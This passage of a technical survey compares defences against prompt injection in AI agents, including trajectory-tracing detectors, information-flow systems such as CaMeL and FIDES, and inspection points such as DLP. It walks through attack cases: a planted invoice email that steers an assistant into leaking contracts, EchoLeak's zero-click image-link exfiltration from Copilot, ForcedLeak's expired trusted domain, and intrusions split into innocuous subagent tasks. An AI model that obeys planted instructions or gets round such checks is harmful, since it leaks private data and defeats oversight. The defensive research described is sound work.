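5. Starting from the suspicious call, it follows misaligned edges backward until it finds no earlier one. If the path begins with content from outside, it reports an injection, the source and the chain of tool calls. Otherwise it does not blame an injection, because the agent may simply have made a mistake.

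The authorisation check in step 4 uses a knowledge base of common operations to fill in what a request leaves out. In one example, a user asks the agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to a named auditor. The knowledge base lists finding and reading a file as normal preparation for sending it, so those steps pass the check, but sending the payroll file itself would fail.

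The check also lets users tell an agent to follow an outside document, the kind of request that led to all of MELON's false alarms on harmless tasks. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file may supply the payee and the amount but no new tasks. If a user asks it to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may supply steps, but any other file the manual mentions may supply only data. This limits what an attacker can add, though someone who can edit the bill can still change the payee.

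The developers mixed logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, with five months of ordinary logs from a Codex environment. The ordinary logs contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls, while a typical attack had about three calls. The table gives the results for 300 attacks from each benchmark.

| Measure | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks identified as injections | 98.67% | 96.00% |
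| Injection point located exactly | 93.33% | 95.00% |
| Share of the malicious calls recovered | 89.24% | 91.25% |
| Share of the recovered calls that were malicious | 91.11% | 96.00% |

These figures measure how well AgentTracer explains an attack that someone has already noticed, not what share of attacks it would find in logs nobody had reason to examine.

In a comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer located the injection point in 94%. AgentArmor, the next best method, located it in 76%, and Codex did so in 70% when it analysed the raw logs directly. AgentArmor recovered more of the malicious calls than AgentTracer (94% against 88%), but almost half of the calls it returned were harmless. AgentTracer's developers had to rebuild some of the other methods from published descriptions, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

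The links between steps improved AgentTracer's results in a further test on 100 attacks. When the developers replaced its graph with one that simply joined each call to the next in time, accuracy in locating the injection point fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. When they kept the graph but had a language model judge each edge directly against the user's request, accuracy fell to 64%. The second result supports spelling out what a user has authorised before checking actions against it.

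AgentTracer's authorisation check would raise many alarms if a company used it alone. On 100 logs without injections, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate edges as misaligned, or 3.5%. It correctly marked another 25 edges where the agent had strayed from the request without any attacker involved. Alerting on every marked edge would therefore have produced 38 alarms with no attack. Requiring a path back to outside content should remove many of these alarms, but the developers did not run that part of the system on these logs.

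### DriftNet: a model trained on labelled trajectories

Another option is to train a model on examples of attacks instead of writing rules or building a graph. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, published in September, describe a small model that examines a logged trajectory and labels each step. An investigator can use the labels to decide which actions to undo and which source to distrust. The model works as follows:

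1. It writes each step as one line of text containing the tool's name, the agent's reasoning, the arguments and the tool output.
2. An existing sentence encoder converts the line into 768 numbers that represent its meaning.
3. The model adds four numbers based on the step's arguments and a list of the user's contacts. These record, for example, whether the agent is using an email address or web link from outside the user's known world.
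4. A small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, processes all the steps together. Its representation of each step therefore depends on what came before and after.
5. One output gives the probability that an injection took over the agent. Another labels each step as benign, an injection point, hijacked, or a failed injection.

In the invoice example, the mailbox search should be labelled benign, the step that reads the emails should be labelled an injection point, and the last two steps should be labelled hijacked. If the assistant had read the planted email but still finished the summary and done nothing else, the reading step should be labelled a failed injection. The company could then block the sender without having to undo anything.

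Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained only the transformer and its outputs, about 1.8 million parameters, and kept the sentence encoder fixed. Training minimised the sum of two errors, L = L_trajectory + L_step, one for the verdict on the trajectory and one for the step labels. Failed injections make up only 2.1% of the steps, so the researchers weighted errors on them about 35 times as heavily as errors on benign steps. Without this weighting, the model could have misclassified failed injections with little effect on the total error.

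The training and test data come from AgentDrift, which the same two researchers built. It contains 12,536 artificial trajectories with 71,024 labelled steps, covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Besides ordinary tasks and successful attacks, it includes attacks that the agent resisted and "hard negatives", harmless trajectories that resemble attacks, such as one with a genuine security warning. In some successful attacks the agent obeys the injection for one or two steps and then returns to its task, and in others it acts on the injection only after several harmless steps.

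On 1,722 test trajectories, DriftNet flagged 98.5% of the attacks (recall), and 98.2% of the trajectories it flagged were real attacks (precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.983. The table compares DriftNet with a simple baseline that used six numbers, including the count of suspicious keywords and the number of outside recipients.

| Type of trajectory | Number | Flagged by baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
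|---|---|---|---|
| Every step after the injection hijacked | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| One or two steps hijacked, then recovery | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed action | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary task | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The baseline did well when an attack took over the rest of the task, but missed most of the attacks that affected only a step or two. It also flagged attacks the agent had resisted almost twice as often as ordinary tasks, because the injected text was still in the log. DriftNet flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks and identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the successful ones. On these data, the context around each step adds a lot of information that keywords and counts lack.

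### How closely DriftNet's test data resemble its training data

The test data closely resemble the training data because one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated every trajectory, including the harmless ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain kept the task templates in the test set separate from those in training, so DriftNet could not succeed by memorising tasks. But it could still have learned patterns specific to Llama's output.

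The collection also reuses its fictional worlds of users and organisations, and each world tends to appear with one type of trajectory. The researchers found that a lookup table using only the world's identity correctly classified 86.9% of test trajectories as attacked or not, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common answer. The four numbers based on the contact list do not identify the world, but the sentence encoder receives the names and addresses in the text.

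Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that this shortcut cannot explain the step labels, since the model cannot identify which step contains the injection from the world alone. That is a good argument against the lookup as a full explanation, but every attack in the collection follows one of three set patterns of labels. Regularities in position may therefore help with the steps too, like the shortcut Kale and Vishwanath found in AgentDojo. A fairer test would use trajectories from real agents, or at least from other models and fictional worlds that DriftNet had not seen in training. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend both.

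DriftNet's mistakes suggest what would be difficult in practice. Of the 12 attacks it missed, 11 involved only internal actions, such as freezing a card or moving an email, so the contact list did not help. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, which suggests an error in the data. Several of the 14 false alarms came from ordinary web browsing, where links to unfamiliar sites are normal. Nearly all the mistakes had scores close to 0 or 1, so changing the threshold would correct few of them.

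DriftNet was also tested only on completed logs, after any harm was done. When it labels the planted email, it can use the assistant's later actions as evidence, such as opening the contracts and writing to a stranger. A version that ran during the task would have less evidence. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest that it could flag the injection point after the first hijacked action, which in the invoice example is opening the contracts folder. That would be early enough to stop the email to the stranger, but they have not tested it.

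### Joining sessions, memories and agents

Some attacks extend beyond one task. Suppose on Monday the assistant reads a planted email and saves the stranger's address in its memory as the accountant's. On Thursday, the employee asks it to send some contracts to her accountant. Everything it does on Thursday appears to serve her request. The email that caused the error is in the log of Monday's session, so a search by Thursday's conversation ID would miss it.

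*AgentTracer* proposes joining the two sessions through the saved item. If the path back from a suspicious call ends at a memory entry or a settings file, the system would search the logs for the call that created or changed it, build a graph of that earlier session, and connect the two graphs at the shared item. The developers tried this on 45 cross-session attacks and located the injection point in more than 85% of them. They left the result out of their main evaluation because the sample was too small and covered too few situations. To support such searches, an application needs a permanent ID for each memory entry and a log of every change.

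Work passed between agents raises a similar problem. If one agent starts another through a logged tool call, as in Sentry's example, the parent span connects them. But if the first agent leaves instructions in a shared document that the second opens an hour later, there is no parent span, so the document's ID has to link them. Drupal's improvised format tags a parent agent and its subagents with the same thread ID. This groups their calls, but identifying which agent made each call requires a separate field.

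A person can also split a harmful request into harmless parts. An employee who wants to take a customer list to a competitor could ask for one customer at a time over fifty sessions, or spread the requests over several agents. Each request would look like a routine lookup. To detect this, a company could count the customer records that each person's agents retrieve in a week, across all sessions and agents, and flag anyone who exceeds a limit. This requires a user ID, which is one of the fields missing from OpenTelemetry's agent conventions. The limit might also flag a salesperson who looks up many customers for work, and it could miss an employee who spreads the lookups over enough weeks.

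Counting requests works only if they are alike. If a user asks who approves payments in one request, how the company formats its invoices in another, and for a message to the approver in a third, a detector has to infer a purpose that the user never states. Neither DriftNet nor AgentTracer covers this case, because both look for instructions that arrive in outside content, and here the user is the attacker. DriftNet also judges each trajectory on its own.

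### Missing logs, shared accounts, paraphrase and long tasks

A log can be incomplete even when a company records content. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If a company keeps a random 10%, it has a 10% chance of recording an attack within one session, but only a 1% chance of recording both halves of an attack that spans two independently sampled sessions. OpenTelemetry allows software to store the content of every call, even if the company discards the span. It also lets developers shorten long messages, which could remove an instruction near the end of an email.

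Other steps never appear in the agent's log as separate entries. An agent may run a script that changes dozens of files, while the log contains just one tool call. *AgentTracer* suggests recording the script's actions at the operating-system level and linking those records to the call that launched the script. Some agents also record no reasoning, which removes the evidence AgentTracer uses to connect steps. *AgentTracer* expects accuracy to fall in that case and points to its weaker results from joining calls by time alone.

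Shared service accounts make it hard to combine logs from different systems. If the mail tool signs in with one account for the whole company, the mail server records the same sender for every employee and agent. An investigator then has to match messages to agent sessions by time, which becomes unreliable when several agents send mail within the same few seconds. Giving each agent its own identity solves part of the problem. The mail tool could also attach the tool call's ID to each message, so the server's log and the agent's log share a value.

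Links based on matching text break when an agent paraphrases. An email address usually passes through an agent unchanged, because the message would not arrive otherwise, but a summary of a contract may share no phrase with the original. A program that looks for copied text could therefore trace the recipient but not the contents. AgentTracer relies on the agent's reasoning to avoid this, but it may attach a link to the wrong node when one item has different names, such as "the supplier agreement" in the reasoning and "contract_v3" in the log.

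Long tasks are difficult for every method. DriftNet's trajectories have between 3 and 11 steps, fewer than the 18 tool calls in AgentDojo's longest task, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain have not tested it on longer ones. A language model can review more steps, but in AgentTracer's tests, having a model search the full history took 31% more time and 51% more tokens, while accuracy stayed about the same. AgentTracer's standard search starts from the user's most recent request to avoid this extra work, so it can miss an instruction the agent read while working on an earlier request.

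## The case for limiting what a deceived agent can do

Injection detectors, task checks and trajectory models prevent harm only if they detect an attack in time. Some security researchers assume these controls will sometimes fail, so they want to restrict the agent enough that even a successful injection cannot cause serious damage. In the invoice example, the assistant might try to obey the planted email but would have no way to send the contracts to a stranger.

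### Why detection may never be enough

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that they can fix a language model. He therefore advises developers to imagine that the attacker can use the agent's tools directly, and to work out the worst that could happen. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

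In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and he calls 95% a failing grade in web application security. An attacker can try more than once. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends 20 different emails has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The attacks are also becoming harder to recognise. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving a person with a plausible story. One attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, looked like a routine office email. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI says that classifiers placed between an agent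 and the outside world don't usually catch such attacks, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. The post gives no detection rates, but the argument fits PromptGuard 2's difficulty with polite requests in ordinary language.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds, and the cap applies whether or not the worker spots the lie. OpenAI also relies on the model to resist attacks. It says most of the attacks it knows of fail because ChatGPT's safety training leads it to refuse.

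### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data and communicating externally. An agent with all three can receive an attacker's instruction, find something worth stealing and send it out. The invoice assistant has all three, and removing any one would prevent the theft. The two-flag rule for outgoing messages applies this limit while the agent works.

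Willison wants people to avoid combining the three abilities when they choose their tools. This is difficult for users who connect tools from different makers, because a single tool can supply all three. His example is a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, open private code and publish changes.

The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can also do damage without sending data anywhere, for example by deleting files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third ability to include changing anything. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

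- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must provide another reliable check.

The company in the invoice example could restrict the assistant to reading email from trusted suppliers, although an attacker could still send email from a hijacked supplier account. Removing the assistant's access to private data would make it useless for this job. The most practical choice is probably to let it send email only to approved recipients, or only after the employee has checked the draft.

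An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For instance, it might research a subject on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. The rule also suits background tasks poorly, since nobody is available to approve an action.

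### Rules, permissions and confirmation

A default-deny rule refuses every tool call that the policy does not explicitly allow. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel:

1. If the agent chose the call without any influence from untrusted data, the software allows it.
2. Otherwise, the software looks up the channel's members. If all of them may already read the content, it allows the call.
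3. If some of them may not, it shows the user who they are and asks for a decision.
4. If it cannot reach any of these decisions, it refuses the call.

Ordinary code makes this decision, so an attacker cannot talk it into an exception.

Developers can also limit an agent to its user's permissions. This keeps a deceived assistant out of other employees' files, but it does not stop the invoice attack, because the employee herself can open the contracts. David C recommends a stricter principle, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it processes. Under this rule, the assistant could not open the contracts or send mail as the employee after reading the stranger's email, but it also could not look up a contract to answer a genuine supplier's question.

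Human confirmation lets the user allow an exception to a limit. ChatGPT's Safe Url feature is designed to detect when the assistant would send a third party something it learned in the conversation, including through a link's address. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. Confirmation protects users only if they read the request, and people pay less attention as requests multiply.

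### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines several of these limits. It develops Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarize this month's invoices and email the summary to her accountant.

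1. A privileged model receives her request and the tool descriptions, but none of the emails. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program searches for invoices, summarises them, finds the accountant's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable, and the privileged model never reads them.
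3. When the program needs something from the emails, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a summary or an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. New values inherit the restrictions of the values they came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. It then allows or denies the call.

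The planted email cannot add a step that opens the contracts folder, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. The program can include branches, such as one for months with no invoices, but an attacker can only influence which existing branch it takes.

A fixed plan does not protect the values inside it. The planted email might lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as the accountant's, and the program would then send the summary there. The labels are meant to prevent this by recording that the address came from an outsider's email, so that a policy can block its use as a recipient.

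CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the tool call. If a long plan lacks a required approval, CaMeL may not discover this until the last step. CaMeLoT instead converts the plan into a diagram of its possible states and checks every path before any tool runs. One of its rules for payments is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted data. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model so that the model can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

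### What CaMeL costs in utility

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. They compared CaMeL with their own system, CapLite, and with Progent, in which the agent's model writes a list of permitted calls for each task. The attacks used one fixed style of injection.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per task |
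|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and 17 of those were on a single model. But agents using it completed fewer than half of the tasks they could do without a defence, and used more than three times as many tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from an adapted version of CaMeL, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

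Much of this loss occurs because the planning model fails to write a working program. For eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of the final programs would not run, and for one model, 68% would not. Within the Gemma 4 family, the share of tasks without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger. These results therefore probably overstate the loss a company would see with a leading commercial model. In the AttriGuard tests, the loss was about 20%.

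*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack when its policies were on, but again lost much of its utility. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. Separating the planner from the data is therefore not always enough, and some of the protection depends on policies that someone has to write.

### FIDES: keeping the agent loop

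Microsoft's FIDES also uses labels and a quarantined model, but it lets the agent choose each step after the previous one, without requiring a complete plan at the start. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives every piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list its permitted readers. When a tool returns untrusted data to a trusted conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

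Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the content of the data. If a user asks it to create a calendar event when an email requests a meeting, the agent can have the quarantined model answer yes or no to whether the email does so. An attacker might cause the wrong answer, but a single yes or no is too little to carry a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool.

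FIDES can apply two main policies before a tool call. One allows an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The other allows information to leave only if every recipient may read it. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to know them, has emailed to ask about them. The agent reads both emails before it replies. Text based on both can go only to people who may read both, which here means only Alex ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}). FIDES therefore stops the agent from replying to Marco on its own, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

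On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. The benchmark's own count with policies on was three, but the researchers excluded those attacks after inspecting them. One of their grounds for excluding an attack was that the policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker could still get the agent to do something the policy allowed.

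With its policies on and no attack present, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the environment, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent without policies. A stronger model reduced the loss in the travel environment, where FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. These models are old, and the tests did not include the restricted yes-or-no answers, so the results do not show how much those answers help.

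### The detection camp's reply

People who favour detection can object that the steps in many useful tasks depend on what the agent reads. An employee who tells her assistant to handle the requests in an email wants the email to determine the steps. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these by design. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that most defences cannot support such tasks.

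Other kinds of defence also struggle with tasks that require the agent to change course. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that require more such changes than AgentDojo's. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, did best, but its utility under attack fell from about 80% on AgentDojo to 53.4% on the new tasks, and attacks succeeded more than four times as often.

Someone also has to write the policies. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels from its inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy. AgentDojo's four simulated environments alone have 74 tools. Progent's results are evidence against having the agent's model write the policies instead. The generated policies let through 676 attacks across 14 of the 15 models and blocked 25% to 77% of the changes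 that agents attempted under attack.

CapLite avoids both problems by using fixed code to derive its rules from the tool descriptions. It allows an action that changes something only if the user's request states every detail that determines whom or what the action affects, such as the recipient or the amount. This rule stopped every attack in the test, but a request to email "my accountant" would need confirmation because it does not give the address.

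The most serious objection is that a deceived agent can do harm through actions the policy permits. Suppose the planted email leads the quarantined model to put the attacker's bank account in the invoice summary. The assistant takes only the steps the employee asked for and shows the result only to her, so it breaks no rule about tools or recipients. If she then pays that account, the attack has worked. CapLite likewise leaves the text of messages and the final answer unprotected. An injection detector might catch the planted instruction, which is a good reason to keep one alongside strict limits.

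The guarantees can also fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that succeeded against a group of agents even though each one ran CaMeL. In the paper's wider tests, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. It fell to zero with a new version that keeps instructions and untrusted data apart when one agent calls another. These tests did not use CaMeL's policies, so the figures measure only the protection of the plan. The new version reduced utility somewhat, but less with more capable models.

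### What traces are still for

Logs are still needed when an agent's actions are limited. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full inputs and outputs as well as its tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to find an injection that works, and failed tool calls may reveal those attempts before one succeeds. A default-deny policy makes this evidence easier to find because each refusal shows that the agent tried to make a call the rules did not allow.

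Labels also supply information that ordinary traces lack. FIDES records the labels and the policy decision for each call, and CaMeL's interpreter keeps a graph of how values flow through the program. An investigator can look up where a recipient's address came from, whereas AgentTracer has to infer it. The graph does not cover steps outside the interpreter, such as the employee's decision to pay an account named in a false summary.

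### Deployment in 2026

Simple limits have reached products sooner than complete systems like CaMeL. OpenAI uses Safe Url in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Deep Research. Google's agent gateway blocks unregistered remote tools by default. The agent OpenClaw can run tool calls in separate containers, which restrict the files and programs those calls can reach, but Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users have to turn this on.

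Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, and developers can add it to their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as experimental and optional. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public, so an oversight can open a security gap without warning. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, everything the agent does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text or keeps it hidden in a variable. In a long session, this could block a lot of legitimate work or ask the user for many approvals.

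GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for the same labels, but only for selected tools from GitHub's own server, and users must switch it on. Claude Code has moved in the other direction. Its auto mode is now the default, so a classifier judges many actions that once needed the user's approval.

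## What each inspection point can see

DLP vendors can now place scanners between an agent and its tools, where they receive the agent's calls and the results. Whether runtime detection can add anything to a well-fitted gateway and DLP depends on what information each control has when it must allow or block an action.

### The invoice attack at six inspection points

In the invoice attack, the employee asks for a summary of this month's supplier invoices, and a planted email leads the assistant to open the contracts folder and email a summary of the contracts to a stranger. The table covers the case where the assistant's traffic reaches every control and each control works as designed. The case is hard for scanners because the planted request is polite and the assistant describes the contracts in its own words. The verdicts are predictions based on how the controls work, not test results.

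| Inspection point | Information it receives | Likely verdict | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web gateway | A connection to the approved mail service | Allow | Who will receive the message |
| DLP on outgoing mail | The message and its recipient | Allow, since the text matches no pattern, record or fingerprint | What the employee asked for |
| Agent gateway scoring single messages | Each tool call and each result, one at a time | Allow all of them | How the calls relate to the request and to each other |
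| Injection detector | The text of the planted email | Probably allow, since the request is polite | What the employee asked for |
| Task check | The employee's request and each proposed call | Probably block the outgoing message | Where the recipient's address came from |
| Trajectory correlation | The request, the calls, the results and their sources | Hold the message if the check runs live, or trace the theft afterwards | Whether the employee would approve |

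The web gateway, DLP and the agent gateway allow the message because the company has approved the mail service, the assistant has permission to use it, and the text breaks no rule. The agent gateway may also have received the employee's request and the planted email, but it does not compare them with the message. DLP on the mail server never receives them.

A company could still stop this attack by letting the assistant write only to approved recipients. Enforcing that rule requires no information about the planted email or the employee's request, which is the best argument that a well-configured gateway is enough. However, the assistant can't write to a new supplier until someone adds an exception. The rule also relies on the approved destinations being safe, which was the weak point in two real cases, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak.

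The controls that receive more information act at different times. Only the injection detector can act before the assistant reads the planted email. A task check could stop the assistant from opening the contracts folder, but an assistant might reasonably look up a contract to check a price on an invoice. A cautious task check would probably allow that step and block only the outgoing message. That is early enough to prevent a theft, because nothing has left the company yet.

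Even full trajectory correlation can't always distinguish an attack from a wanted reply to a genuine supplier, because both can involve the same links between steps. A system can use correlation to ask the employee a much better question, such as whether she wants to send contract terms to an address from this particular email, but she still has to decide.

### A leak that DLP catches and the others miss

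Suppose the employee instead asks the assistant to send her department's budget spreadsheet to a consultant, and types the consultant's address herself. She has forgotten that a second sheet lists her colleagues' names and bank account numbers. The assistant sends the spreadsheet as she asked.

An injection detector finds no planted instruction in the spreadsheet. A task check finds that the right file is going to the right person. The two-flag rule does not trigger because the assistant has read nothing from an outsider in this session. A provenance graph traces the action to the employee's request. The web gateway allows the connection because the mail service is approved.

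DLP compares the values in the attachment with the payroll table the company loaded, matches the names and account numbers, and blocks the message. An agent gateway running the same DLP rules would block it too. The other controls look for departures from what the user wanted, and there are none here. Catching this message depends on the company having marked these account numbers as data that must not leave, and only the DLP policy contains that information.

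A general language model used as a task checker might flag the account numbers, but this would be a guess, because some consultants do run payroll. Comparing the action with the request also fails to catch a dishonest employee who asks the assistant to send a customer list to her private address, because the two match.

### EchoLeak: data leaving through a Microsoft service

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working demonstration and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, before the researchers published their findings in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

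Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from published accounts. In general terms, it had four stages:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request to a person. Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about internal work. Copilot retrieves the outsider's email along with internal documents.
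3. Copilot writes an answer containing a link to an outside image, with confidential text in the link's address. Copilot's filter for outside links does not recognise the link's format.
4. The employee's mail or chat program loads the image automatically. The program accepts images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetches the outside address on the program's behalf.

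The employee didn't need to click anything. At most, she would have noticed what looked like a broken image. The planted email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to cite it.

A company's web gateway would have recorded a routine connection from the employee's program to Microsoft. Microsoft's own service made the request to the attacker's server from outside the company's network. DLP could have helped only if it searched web addresses for confidential text and the text matched a rule. Reddy and Gujral expect such detectors on outgoing traffic to miss the final leak.

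This case is also hard for some runtime controls to catch. The injection classifier missed the email because its text could have been meant for a person, which is also why polite requests are hard to detect in general. A task check that inspects only tool calls would have found no sending call, because Copilot could not send email on its own. The data left through the answer itself, so the check would have to cover the answer before the employee's program displayed it.

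At that point, a simple comparison of sources could have exposed the attack, because the link's destination came from an outsider's email and the text attached to it came from internal documents. Copilot's application had retrieved both, so it could have labeled each with its source. The approved list recorded only that Teams was a Microsoft service.

Reddy and Gujral also chart which of eight defences would stop each part of the attack. They expect four to prevent the final leak: a list of allowed web addresses, strict limits on what the program may load, a proxy that loads only images with a valid signature, and human approval. This favours controls on outgoing traffic. However, the chart is theoretical, since they ran no experiments, and some of its marks are hard to reconcile with the attack. They mark the allow list as a pass although the real attack went through an allowed service,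 so they must be assuming a list that excludes such relays. They mark using only internal sources by default as a fail, although they argue that EchoLeak could not work if Copilot never used unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

EchoLeak was an elaborate version of a common attack. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) counts a dozen earlier products in which planted instructions led a model to put private data in a link.

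### ForcedLeak: a trusted domain that had expired

ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in a web form that companies use to collect details from potential customers. Salesforce stored the entry as an ordinary sales lead. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent gathered email addresses from the customer database and included them in a request to an outside server.

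Salesforce had let the registration of one domain on its trusted list expire. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that an attacker could have bought the domain cheaply and used it to receive the data. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4. Salesforce recovered the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), now enforces a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output.

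A gateway using the same list would have allowed the request, because the list records domain names, not their current owners. DLP had a better chance here than with EchoLeak. Customers' email addresses are structured data, so an exact-match rule or a limit on customer records per request could have flagged the request. But the scanner would have needed to receive requests made by an agent on Salesforce's platform and decode the addresses inside them, and a customer's own scanner may not have been able to do either.

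A task check would probably have caught ForcedLeak as well, because processing one sales lead does not require other customers' email addresses, let alone sending them to an outside server. A DLP rule in the right place might have been enough to stop it, so ForcedLeak is weaker evidence than EchoLeak that the older tools lack something essential.

Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak by tightening its controls on outbound data, and Microsoft's changes to Copilot reportedly included limits on outside content and links. These changes support using exit controls, which can stop many different injections without recognising any of them. But each product already had a list of approved destinations when the researchers got data past it. Such a list needs maintenance, and approving a service means trusting everything it can be made to do.

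### GTG-1002: an intrusion divided into routine tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

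The attackers were the users, so this was not an indirect injection. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate Claude subagents. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences.

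An injection detector would have found no third-party instructions, though one trained on jailbreaks might have flagged the cover story. A task check would have found that each action matched the request, since the attackers had written the requests. Genuine security testers ask agents to do the same things every day. Unlike intruders, they have permission from the organisation they are testing, but it is impossible to tell from a single request whether that permission exists.

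Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and begun developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

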